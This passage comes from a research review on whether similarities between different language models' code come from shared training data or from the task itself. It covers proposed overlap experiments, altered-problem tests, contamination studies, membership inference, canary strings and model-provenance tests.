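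None of this work separates the influence of the world from the influence of shared text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped words on the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. Words on the same topic often appear together in text, so the paper interprets the alignment as closer to shared statistics of the training data than to a deeper grasp of meaning, but says its data cannot settle the question.

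Removing every document that two corpora share may still leave shared associations, because both corpora describe the same world. Both may associate oaks with acorns, for example, because oaks produce acorns. Convergence on reality could explain why models agree about acorns, but it is much less helpful for explaining arbitrary choices, such as why they name oak when asked for a tree. Convergence on what people usually write could explain both.

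### The missing experiment for code

No published experiment seems to have varied how much training code models share and then measured the similarity of the programs they write. Such an experiment would need to vary both the overlap and how much the task restricts the answer.

The researchers would train pairs of models of the same design on equal-sized sets of files drawn from one large pool of code. The two sets in a pair would have none, half or all of their files in common. Near-copies of a file would have to be kept together when dividing the pool, because programmers copy so much code that a random division would put copies of many files in both sets. Another pair would train on different sources, such as public repositories and programming textbooks. Comparing this pair with one trained on separate files from a single source would show whether a common source matters when the documents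 differ.

Each model would then solve each problem many times. Some problems would have only one practical algorithm, enforced by tests and a time limit, while others would allow several equally good ones. The researchers would score similarity in behaviour, algorithm, structure, names and bugs separately, and compare the scores between models with those between solutions from the same model. Pairs trained on identical files with different seeds would show how similar two models can become when they share all their training data.

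Accuracy must also match, since two models that solve more problems will agree more often for that reason alone. Pairs trained on equal samples from one pool should match automatically, as they did in the experiment by Bommasani and colleagues. For the pair with different sources, the researchers could compare versions saved during training that pass the same share of tests. They should still report results for all the problems, because overlap in training data may itself lead models to solve the same ones.

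The numbers below are invented to show how the results would bear on the question.

| Average similarity between two models' programs | No files shared | All files shared | Effect of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight problems | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Loose problems | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

In this case, the task would account for most of the similarity on tight problems, and overlap would have a substantial effect only where the task leaves a choice. If similarity on tight problems instead rose from 0.45 to 0.80, shared files would be the main cause even on those problems. If similarity were 0.80 in the first column but fell to 0.45 for the pair with different sources, it would depend on the common source rather than on identical files.

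Experiments should compare the base models first, before any post-training. Giving both models the same post-training, and then different post-training, would show how much that stage adds to the similarity of their answers.

Running several experiments in one training run keeps the cost manageable. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments this way, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens of text. The experiments together changed only 1.8% of the tokens and had little effect on overall performance. Models of that size can solve basic programming problems if enough of their training text is code.

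A cheaper experiment could use the same method to get a thousand comparisons from two training runs. Researchers could invent a thousand small programming problems and write two equally good solutions to each, with different names and structure. For each problem, they would decide at random whether both models train on the same solution, each trains on a different one, or neither trains on a solution. Fortier, Chen and West did something similar on a small scale when they added single metaphors during fine-tuning.

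The number of copies would have to vary, because models forget much of their training data. In the experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk, the model scored about one percentage point higher on test questions that appeared four times in its training data, and 19 points higher on questions that appeared 144 times. A solution that appears once in both corpora may therefore leave no detectable trace. The inserted problems could also affect each other, for instance if training on one helps the model solve another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this by continuing to train a partly trained model with different combinations of experiments, and found negligible interactions among their ten.

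Inserting solutions would measure the effect of particular documents, including how often a model copies an arbitrary name it has read. The larger experiment with whole training sets would still be necessary to measure the effect of millions of ordinary files that resemble each other without being copies.

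## Testing models on new and altered problems

Few people can train pairs of language models, but anyone who can use two models can alter a problem so that it keeps its structure but is less like their training text, then check whether their answers are still similar. If the original answers were alike because both models trained on the same solutions, the new answers should be less alike, since those solutions no longer fit. If they were alike because the problem has few good answers, the altered problem has just as few, so the similarity should remain.

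Suppose two models write nearly the same program to find the longest run of rising temperatures in a list. A tester could then ask for the longest run in which each temperature is at least three degrees higher than the one before. That request is much less likely to be on the web, but the best method is still to go through the list once with two counters. If both models still do that, the problem is a good explanation for the similarity. If both also name the counters `cur` and `best` again, they probably didn't copy the names from a solution to this exact problem, but they may have learned the habit from thousands of similar programs. The test is better at ruling out copying from particular documents than at ruling out general habits, because those habits carry over to new problems.

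Each way of altering a programming problem has its own telltale mistake.

| Alteration | What stays the same | Mistake that suggests an old habit |
|---|---|---|
| A problem published after training | The language and the usual techniques | Solving an older problem that resembles it |
| Changed parameters | The method | Using the value from the usual version |
| A renamed or invented library | What the functions do | Calling the real library |
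| An unfamiliar language | The algorithm | Writing the syntax of a familiar language |
| A reversed convention | The form of the rules | Giving the answer that the usual convention would produce |

Almost all experiments of this kind have measured each model's accuracy, not how alike different models' answers are, so they address the question only indirectly. A large fall in accuracy on new or altered problems suggests that a model relied on familiar text, but not that another model relied on the same text.

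### Problems published after training ended

The simplest way to find problems a model hasn't seen is to use ones published after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it trained on. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compared GPT-4o's accuracy on programming problems from before and after its cutoff. In Java, the model solved 52.0% of the earlier problems but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code, accuracy was low throughout and hardly changed. The paper treats the drops as a possible sign of contamination, the presence of test questions or close equivalents in the training data. The OCaml and Haskell results are only weak evidence that the later problems weren't simply harder, because accuracy in those languages was already too low to fall much.

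Later problems can be harder. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) asked models for test inputs that would send a program along a given path through its code. OpenAI's o3-mini, with a training cutoff of October 2023, was 0.89 times as accurate on programs from after that date as on earlier ones. Three models with cutoffs after the newest program in the collection declined by a similar proportion, which a cutoff can't explain. The later paths were longer, averaging 289 statements compared with 220 for the earlier ones.

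The same control would work for similarity. If two models with early cutoffs give less similar answers to later problems than to earlier ones, a tester should check whether two models with late cutoffs do the same. If they do, missing training text probably doesn't explain the drop in similarity.

Accuracy can also rise after the cutoff. *EvoOtter* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system succeeded on 48.1% of 162 bugs from before the model's release and 54.6% of 227 later ones, perhaps because the later ones were easier. The comparison is also imprecise because a model's training ends before its release, so some of the earlier bugs may have been new to it too.

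The dividing date has to fall after the training data of every model in the comparison ends. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) split 1,000 data-science tasks by whether the original question appeared on Stack Overflow before or after June 2024. Across 16 models, pass rates averaged 3.5% lower on the 96 later tasks. But the models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026, which probably trained on text from after June 2024, so the later questions may not have been new to them.

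A test of cross-model similarity needs problems that are newer than all the training data of both models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on model-written code, reports that the training data for Anthropic's current models and for Grok 4.7 run to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer problems. Post-training data can be more recent than pretraining data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the pretraining data end in September 2025 and the post-training data end in May 2026. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot.

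### Old problems in new words

A newly published problem may still closely resemble an old one, and resemblance to training text can greatly affect whether a model solves it. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan ranked test problems by how closely their correct solutions resembled programs in a model's training data. The largest StarCoderBase model solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the top tenth and 22% of those in the bottom tenth. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, it solved 75% and 31%, though a tenth of that set is only about 16 problems. These comparisons do not adjust for problem difficulty.

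A search for matching text misses problems that have the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these semantic duplicates. For example, a puzzle about a robot crossing a grid and one about a lorry crossing a city could both require finding the same shortest route. The researchers compared test problems with 1% of OLMo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data, and had a Gemini model judge the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 77.5% of 468 problems from the contest site CodeForces. When they checked only the closest match for each CodeForces problem, they found duplicates for just 28.4%, so a wider search would probably find more. Texts that covered only part of a problem could also count as duplicates, so not every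 duplicate reveals a whole solution.

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of test problems can also improve a model's score. OLMo 3 originally solved 46.4% of the MBPP problems. After fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of half of them, it solved 55.1% of that half. It also solved 53.6% of the other half, even though the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of those problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture, using murder-mystery puzzles that had no duplicates in OLMo 3's original data. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 10,000 ordinary examples, and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of some of the puzzles. The first copy scored 50.0% on the puzzles. The second scored 66.4% on puzzles with duplicates in its training data and 54.4% on the rest. When they repeated the experiment with a Qwen3 model, scores rose only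 on the puzzles with duplicates.

These results show that "unseen" is a matter of degree. A contest problem from last week may require the same calculation as one from 2015, and two models that solve it in the same way may both have learned the method from the older problem. The 77.5% figure doesn't apply directly to problems published after a cutoff, because the study did not select its problems that way, but people who write new problems often reuse old ideas. Two companies could also train on different wordings of the same problem, which would give their models a common source of ideas even if their training data shared no near-identical documents.

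### Changed parameters

A tester can control the alteration more closely by changing the numbers in a problem. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, write templates with blanks for the values. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from position p₁ to position p₂. Filling the blanks with 1 and 8 gives one question, and filling them with 100 and 200 gives another. The neighbourhood of a template T is the set of all the questions it can produce:

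N(T) = {T(v₁, …, vₙ) : each vᵢ is in Vᵢ and C(v₁, …, vₙ) holds}

Vᵢ is the set of values allowed in blank i, and C is a condition on the combination of values, such as p₂ ≥ p₁.

Honarvar and colleagues wrote 60 templates from scratch so that the questions would not closely match any online. They collected 1.32 million answers from 22 models at two temperature settings. They ran each answer on fixed tests and compared its output with a correct program's on random inputs. For each neighbourhood, they measured the share of correct answers, the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once, and the share it answered correctly every time. The models solved some neighbourhoods completely, others not at all, and many only in part. Even the stronger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed some questions.

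Those gaps could help in testing for shared data, although each of the three scores describes only one model. Changing the positions from 1 and 8 to 100 and 200 hardly changes the program, so if two models both failed only on 100 and 200, the algorithm's difficulty would not explain the failures well. The models might still share a weakness with larger numbers. It would be better evidence of shared data if both models used the same wrong value. For example, if a tester asked for the prime numbers below 90 and both programs stopped at 100, both models would probably have reproduced the usual version of the exercise.

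Changing the numbers in a problem is a particularly good way to expose word-for-word copying. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With the most copies, the models reached the highest possible performance on the original problems. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even the largest model solved at most 0.04% of them, about the same as a model trained without the test.

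However, these models had at most 344 million parameters and could hardly solve the problems without memorising them. A capable model may learn a method from one page and adapt it to new numbers, so its accuracy would not drop when the numbers changed. If two models learned the method from the same page, their answers to the altered problems could also remain similar.

### New names and reversed rules

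A tester could rename every function in a familiar library, or invent a library with a different design, and give both models the new manual. If both models ignored the manual and wrote code that called the same real library, the new task could not explain their agreement. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this that measures similarity between models.

In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) tested models on 40 beginners' exercises. Replacing the variable names with random ones significantly reduced the share that OpenAI's Codex solved. In a separate test, superficial changes to the problem descriptions affected the newer ChatGPT much less than Codex, so a result for one generation of models may not apply to the next.

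Reversed conventions provide a sharper test because a model that follows the usual convention will give a particular wrong answer. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven models the formal rules of a small language based on C and asked them to predict the final values of a program's variables. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian alphabet. The table gives the accuracy of five models on 162 short programs, with the rules written in one of the study's two notations.

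| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar letters | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Both alterations required the models to follow new rules, but swapping the meanings usually lowered accuracy more. Difficulty alone does not easily explain the difference, so old associations probably interfered. Gemini was an exception, and the size of the effect varied with the notation. When the researchers wrote the rules in the other notation, QwQ's accuracy with swapped meanings was only 7%.

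This experiment shows why answers that stay similar after a problem is altered may not be dictated by the task. Under the swapped rules, `x = 7 + 2` sets x to 5. If two models both ignore the swap, they both answer 9, so their answers still match even though both are wrong. That agreement must come from what they learned about `+`, but they could have learned it from different documents, because nearly every programming text uses the symbol the same way. The accuracy figures don't show how often different models gave the same wrong answer, and the models were asked to predict what programs do, not to write them.

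### Unfamiliar languages

Solving a problem in an obscure programming language requires the same algorithm but leaves a model with little familiar code to draw on. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short problems, such as sorting numbers and checking brackets. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The models then had to write the same programs in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight symbols, for operations such as moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, and no model solved any problems in Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and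 line breaks count as code.

These languages are designed to be hard, so unfamiliarity is not the only reason for the collapse. The results also show that a very hard test can produce meaningless agreement, because two models that fail every Whitespace problem have identical results.

Later in 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra got very different results by letting models run and correct their programs (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). In four of the same languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%. For the languages closest to raw machine operations, GPT-5.4 and Opus often wrote a Python program that generated the required code, although the prompt had not suggested this.

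Models from two rival companies therefore found the same strategy for a language with little public code. The strategy's usefulness is a good explanation. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 problems and Opus solved 64 when they wrote Python programs to generate the code. When the researchers forbade generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 and Opus solved 27. The choice of Python looks more like a habit, at least for GPT-5.4, since it solved 79 problems with generators in Rust and 77 with JavaScript.

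The experiment also shows that changing the required language does not remove the influence of familiar code. A model can write a Python program that generates the final program, using what it has learned about writing Python. A test of similarity in an unfamiliar language would have to forbid these generators or measure their similarity separately from that of the final programs.

### Separating difficulty from shared text

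The main objection to all these tests is that altered problems are usually harder, and models agree less when they are less accurate, whatever text they trained on. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), for example, ran programs written by four models on about 25 inputs for each of 164 Python problems. All four programs gave the same outputs on 147 problems, and those answers were correct 95.2% of the time. On the other 17, the most common answer was correct 52.9% of the time.

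In this invented example, two models each solve 90% of the original problems and 60% of the altered ones, and their failures are independent. When one or both fail, they use the same algorithm 10% of the time. The middle column shows the results if altering the problems only makes them harder, and the last column shows the results if it also removes the effect of solutions that both models trained on.

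| Invented figures | Original problems | Altered: harder only | Altered: harder, and shared solutions no longer help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the problem | 81% | 36% | 36% |
| Same algorithm when both solve it | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Same algorithm across all problems | 59% | 32% | 21% |

Overall similarity falls by almost half in the middle column, even though shared text has no effect there. Comparing only the problems that both models solved corrects for this. Similarity on those problems stays at 70% if the alteration only makes the problems harder, and falls to 40% if shared solutions mattered.

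This repair introduces a smaller bias, because the altered problems that both models solve are likely to be the easiest ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the models use the same algorithm on 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones. If they both solve 40 easy and 40 hard originals, they use the same algorithm on 70% of them. If they both solve 30 easy and 6 hard altered problems, the figure rises to 83%, although the rate within each group is unchanged. The tester can avoid this by keeping only the problems for which both models solved both the original and the altered version.

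The tester can also compare the new problems with older ones that the models solve equally often. In the first example, these would be older problems that each model solves 60% of the time. If the models use the same algorithm on 32% of those too, difficulty is enough to explain the fall. The tester also needs to compare each model's repeated answers with one another, because an unusual request may make them more varied. If the similarity among one model's answers falls by the same amount as the similarity between the two models' answers, the fall may have little to do with what the models share.

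Looking only at solved problems discards the shared mistakes, which may be the best evidence of a common source. Nogueira and colleagues keep these mistakes and account for accuracy by calculating how many joint failures to expect by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the expected number is F₁F₂/T. For two programs that each fail 12 of 30 tests, that is 4.8, so nine joint failures would be well above chance. If each program fails 20 of 30 tests after an alteration, the expected number rises to 13.3, and 13 joint failures would be unremarkable. This baseline ignores differences in difficulty between tests, so the tester would still need to compare tests of similar difficulty.

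Nogueira and colleagues applied this measure to unaltered contest problems. No published study seems to have compared cross-model similarity on original and altered programming problems while controlling for accuracy. Unlike the training experiments, such a study would need only access to the models and a set of problems with reliable tests.

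## Searching for common text and common ancestry

The methods described so far infer a common source from similarities between models' answers. Researchers can also look for the source directly by searching training data for the text of an answer, testing whether a model was trained on a particular document, or testing whether one model descends from another.

### Finding an answer in the training data

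For an open model, the simplest check is to look up its answer in its training corpus. Search tools make this fast by sorting every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase among trillions of words is like finding a word in a dictionary. Hamilton and Mimno used a simple corpus search to count the name Elias in OLMo 3's data. Exact search misses rewordings, so Spiesberger and colleagues compared vectors to find semantic duplicates.

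Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of test questions in OLMo 3's training data. The model's developer tested it on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, and at least 49.5% of them appeared word for word in the data for its reinforcement learning. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and they think the copies were the likely reason. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so finding a copy doesn't prove that it caused the improvement.

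Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading commercial models, so Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 instead. They gave 3,696 ordinary writing requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, then looked for passages of at least 50 characters that appeared in both the answers and the web text. On average, these passages made up about 7% to 15% of an answer, depending on the model. When the request was for an encyclopedia article, the average was over 27%.

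Fifty characters is only about eight words, so many of these matches are stock phrases. To see how often human writing contains such matches, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on text that people posted after the models' training cutoffs. The median human text contained none, while some models' medians were as high as 7.5%. People's film reviews averaged over 7%, mostly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped most with the web, 122 contained copies of other reviews.

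News articles provide a second baseline. When models wrote about events from before their training cutoffs, almost twice as much of their text matched the web as when they wrote about later events. The models can't have read reports of the later events, so perhaps half of the matching text about earlier events was phrasing that could appear in any news article.

Six of the nine longest matches that Aerni and colleagues examined contained code. None of the requests was a programming task, but some asked for tutorials. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up Nginx, a web server. Some of the matching code was boilerplate, which programmers write in nearly the same way every time. Other passages contained arbitrary variable names and comments that were unlikely to match by chance, which is good evidence that a model had seen the code or a copy of it. However, the study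 compared each model's output with text on the web, not with other models' output, so it doesn't show how often two models reproduced the same page.

### Why a match does not establish a cause

A match in a model's own training corpus shows that the model was exposed to the text, but not that it would have answered differently without the matching document. The line `return items[::-1]` probably appears in every large collection of Python code, and deleting any one copy would change nothing. Spiesberger and colleagues also note that matching problems can result from "parallel evolution", in which people write the same problem independently.

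Similarity to training text can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023), Yauney, Reif and Mimno compared test questions with every document in the Pile, a public training corpus. The questions that a model trained on the Pile answered correctly were no closer to their nearest document than the ones it got wrong. StarCoderBase, as described earlier, did much better on programming problems whose solutions resembled its training data, but that comparison used solutions rather than questions. A document can share a question's topic without helping to answer it, whereas a similar program may contain most of the solution.

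In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues measured the effect of exposure directly by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They used the developer's data in the same order, but replaced a tiny part of it with documents of their own. They chose these documents at random, one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The developer's released model served as the version trained without these documents.

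In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training once on a new document made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average, compared with a paired document left out of training. The figure for scientific papers was 2.3%. But papers left out of training also became about 4.3% more probable per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Related documents can therefore affect a model more than the document that matches its answer. The experiment used a small model and measured probabilities, not written answers, so it can't show how large the effect would be for programs written by a commercial model.

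### Testing whether a model trained on a text

Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to decide whether a text was in its training data. The simplest test computes the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −log p over its tokens. Pretraining minimises this loss, so if it is below a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the model trained on the text. But predictable text, such as a file of boilerplate code, has a low loss even for a model that never trained on that file. A better test subtracts the loss from that of a reference model, ideally one that is identical except that it never trained on the text. A large difference suggests exposure, because predictable text should have a similarly low loss under both models.

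The tester also needs to know the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the test flags a model that was not trained on the text. Measuring it directly would require training the model again without the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is impossible for a large commercial model, because outsiders know neither its full training set nor its exact training procedure, and retraining would cost too much.

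A common shortcut is to run the test on texts the model can't have seen, such as articles from after its training cutoff. But new articles differ from old ones in topic and vocabulary, so the test may detect their age instead of their absence from the training data. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers that didn't use the model beat the published tests on several such collections. Zhang, Das and colleagues object to comparing published articles with unpublished drafts, because other people quote an article once it appears, and a model may pick up its contents from those quotations without having trained on the article itself.

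In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared seen and unseen texts more carefully. They matched the texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, and checked that the unseen texts shared little wording with OLMo 2's training data. They scored 18 tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text looks more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. The best tests averaged only 0.68, while guessing scores 0.5. One of the best tests compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

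The results for code were worse. The eight more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.59 for Python files and 0.64 for Java, compared with 0.88 for a collection of school mathematics problems. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the seen texts to the unseen ones, the AUC of one test changed by 0.42, which is more than the margin by which most of the successful results beat guessing.

Banaei and colleagues had an almost perfect reference model, because they knew exactly which documents separated the two versions. Their main test scored 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents outside the training data, it flagged only 3.8% of those that appeared once in the training data. If a tester applied it to 1,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, it would flag about four of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so most of the flagged documents would not have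 been in the training data.

Showing that two models trained on the same file is harder still. If a file appeared once in each model's training data, and the test detected it independently in each, the test would flag it in both models only about 0.14% of the time. But false positives would tend to coincide, because a file that is unusually easy for one model to predict is probably easy for the other too.

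The test is much more reliable when the model has seen a text repeatedly or when more texts are tested. It detected most scientific papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training on a whole collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was a copy saved before the last stage of pretraining. The test isn't limited to base models, because 89% of the average effect of exposure remained after post-training.

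A tester could therefore test whether two open models both trained on a particular question-and-answer site, even if no single page gave a reliable result. The tester would still need similar pages that neither model had seen, a good reference for each model, and access to their token probabilities. These are rarely available for commercial models.

### Planted and unusual strings

A random string solves the false-positive problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher can later rank that number against the other billion possibilities by the probability a model assigns to each. If the number never reached the model, its rank is random, and the chance that it is among the top k of N possible numbers is at most k/N. For the top 1,000, that chance is one in a million. This calculation needs no information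 about the training data, because the publisher chose the number at random.

If the random number ranks that highly in two rival models, both almost certainly trained on text containing it. A common line such as `for i in range(n):` would be highly probable in both models whether or not they had trained on any of the same files. But the match on the random number doesn't show how it got into each model's training data. Both developers may have collected the same article, different pages that quoted it, or text from an older model that had memorised it.

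BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, contains a long random code called a canary string, which developers can use to filter the tests out of their training data. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can all reproduce it. The string is too long and random for a model to produce by chance, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must all have trained on text that contained it.

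The string is excellent evidence of some overlap, but it is little help in estimating how much. The string also appears in blog posts and other test collections, so the models may not have trained on BIG-bench's own questions. Google chooses not to filter by the string and uses other methods to remove test questions. A model could therefore reproduce the string even if those methods had removed every question.

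An odd string found only by comparing thousands of answers is weaker evidence than a planted one, because nobody chose it at random beforehand and a large enough search will find some odd matches by chance. A longer match is stronger evidence, since a passage of several hundred characters is very unlikely to match word for word by accident unless it is boilerplate or a famous quotation.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

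Two models can give the same answers because a developer made one by fine-tuning the other. Tests for this usually compare a model's outputs with those of its suspected ancestor and of unrelated models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) applied one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, to 176 language models. The test detected 146 of 160 derived pairs and wrongly flagged 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Such a test might show whether shared ancestry explains the nearly identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, if both models are still available.

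Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, identify a model's likely ancestors with a statistical guarantee. They give the same prompts to the target model and a pool of possible ancestors, and measure how far each candidate's output is from the target's. They then test whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest by more than chance would explain, by shuffling the distances among the candidates for each prompt and repeating the calculation 1,000 times. If it does, they move it to the list of likely ancestors and test the remaining candidates, stopping when none stands out.

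With enough prompts, the list will include every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. When Qiu, Zeng and colleagues hid two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of trials and averaged 2.1 candidates. All the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

The guarantee limits the risk of missing an ancestor but not the risk of wrongly identifying an unrelated model as one. The test checks whether a candidate is unusually close to the target, which could also happen because the two trained on the same data or learned from the same teacher. The short lists show that this seldom happened with randomly chosen candidates, but it could happen more often if the pool contained models that had trained on very similar text.

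*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that avoids this confusion. A model retains a stronger trace of text from late in its training than of text from early on, and its descendants inherit that pattern. The tester checks whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of the original model's training examples. Developers shuffle that order at random, so a model trained separately on the same documents should show no correlation except by chance. The test can therefore distinguish descent from data overlap, but it requires the original model's training order, which few developers publish.

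Distillation is harder to detect than fine-tuning because the student can start from a different base model. One solution is to watermark the teacher in advance with a hidden adjustment that makes it favour certain tokens in certain contexts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on 40,000 passages from a watermarked teacher, then looked for the same preferences in the student's writing. The detector recognised 79% of the student's texts when the teacher was an OLMo model and 81% when it was a DeepSeek model. It flagged only about 1.4% of texts from students whose teachers had no watermark. The method can't detect distillation from unwatermarked teachers, so it can't show where older models got their writing patterns.

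### How models can be both alike and easy to tell apart

Some evidence seems to contradict the idea that models write alike. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified which model wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

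As with the classifiers for code, a classifier can be highly accurate even when the differences between models are small. Suppose two models both compare time to a river in 80% of their metaphors, but one begins 90% of its answers with "Certainly" and the other never does. A classifier could identify the model 95% of the time from the first word alone, even though the ideas are mostly the same. Sun and colleagues found differences of this kind between GPT-4o, which favoured words such as "certainly" and "overall", and Claude, which favoured "according to" and "based on". When they shuffled the words in every answer, their classifier's accuracy fell only to 88.9%, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses.

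Besides differing in style, the models' answers differed somewhat in content. After another model had paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, a classifier trained on the new versions still identified the source model more than 91% of the time. With one-paragraph summaries, accuracy fell to 58.1%, still well above guessing.

Two models being easy to tell apart is not evidence that they trained on different text. Sun and colleagues correctly distinguished a Qwen base model from the assistant made from it 96.8% of the time, although the two share all their pretraining data. Post-training evidently changes a model's style greatly.

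Two further experiments show how strongly a teacher can shape that style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base models with different pretraining, from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy in telling two models from these families apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would score 50%). They also fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen base model, one on answers from a Llama assistant and the other on answers from a Gemma assistant. The classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. These results are some of the best evidence that training on text from other models can cause similarity, at least in style.

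Tracing a commercial model's teacher from its style is much less reliable. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training and then tested it on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT's text, but the classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, and ChatGPT's style may be the most ordinary. In a similar test, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text. Phi-4 can't have been the teacher, because it came out after the version of ChatGPT in the study.

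The same problem affects family trees built from outputs. A program can draw a tree for any group of models by joining the most similar ones first, whatever made them similar. Two rival models that learned from the same teacher model would sit on neighbouring branches, as if they had a common ancestor. A tree also gives each model a single parent, but a model may combine one company's base model with text from several others.

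### What disclosure would add

Developers could answer many of these questions from their own records. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues checked whether 30 developers had published enough for others to judge if their training data contained the public tests on which they reported results. As of September 2024, nine had. Four of these had open training data, and the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published some analysis of the overlap or of how they filtered it out. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues still listed the reporting of this overlap among the industry's weaknesses. Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. The summaries that developers now publish under European law are too general to show this overlap.

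Detailed reports of the overlap between a model's training data and a test would help researchers measure a different overlap, the one between two models' training data. If two developers each listed the test questions that appeared in their training data, researchers could compare the models' wrong answers on questions that appeared in both sets, one set, or neither. They would need to match the questions for difficulty, because widely copied questions may be easier or better known.

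Developers could also measure the overlap in their training data without publishing any text. Each could compute a short fingerprint of every document and give the fingerprints to a third party, who would count the matches. The count would miss paraphrases and the influence of a common teacher model, so developers would also have to name the models that generated their synthetic data.

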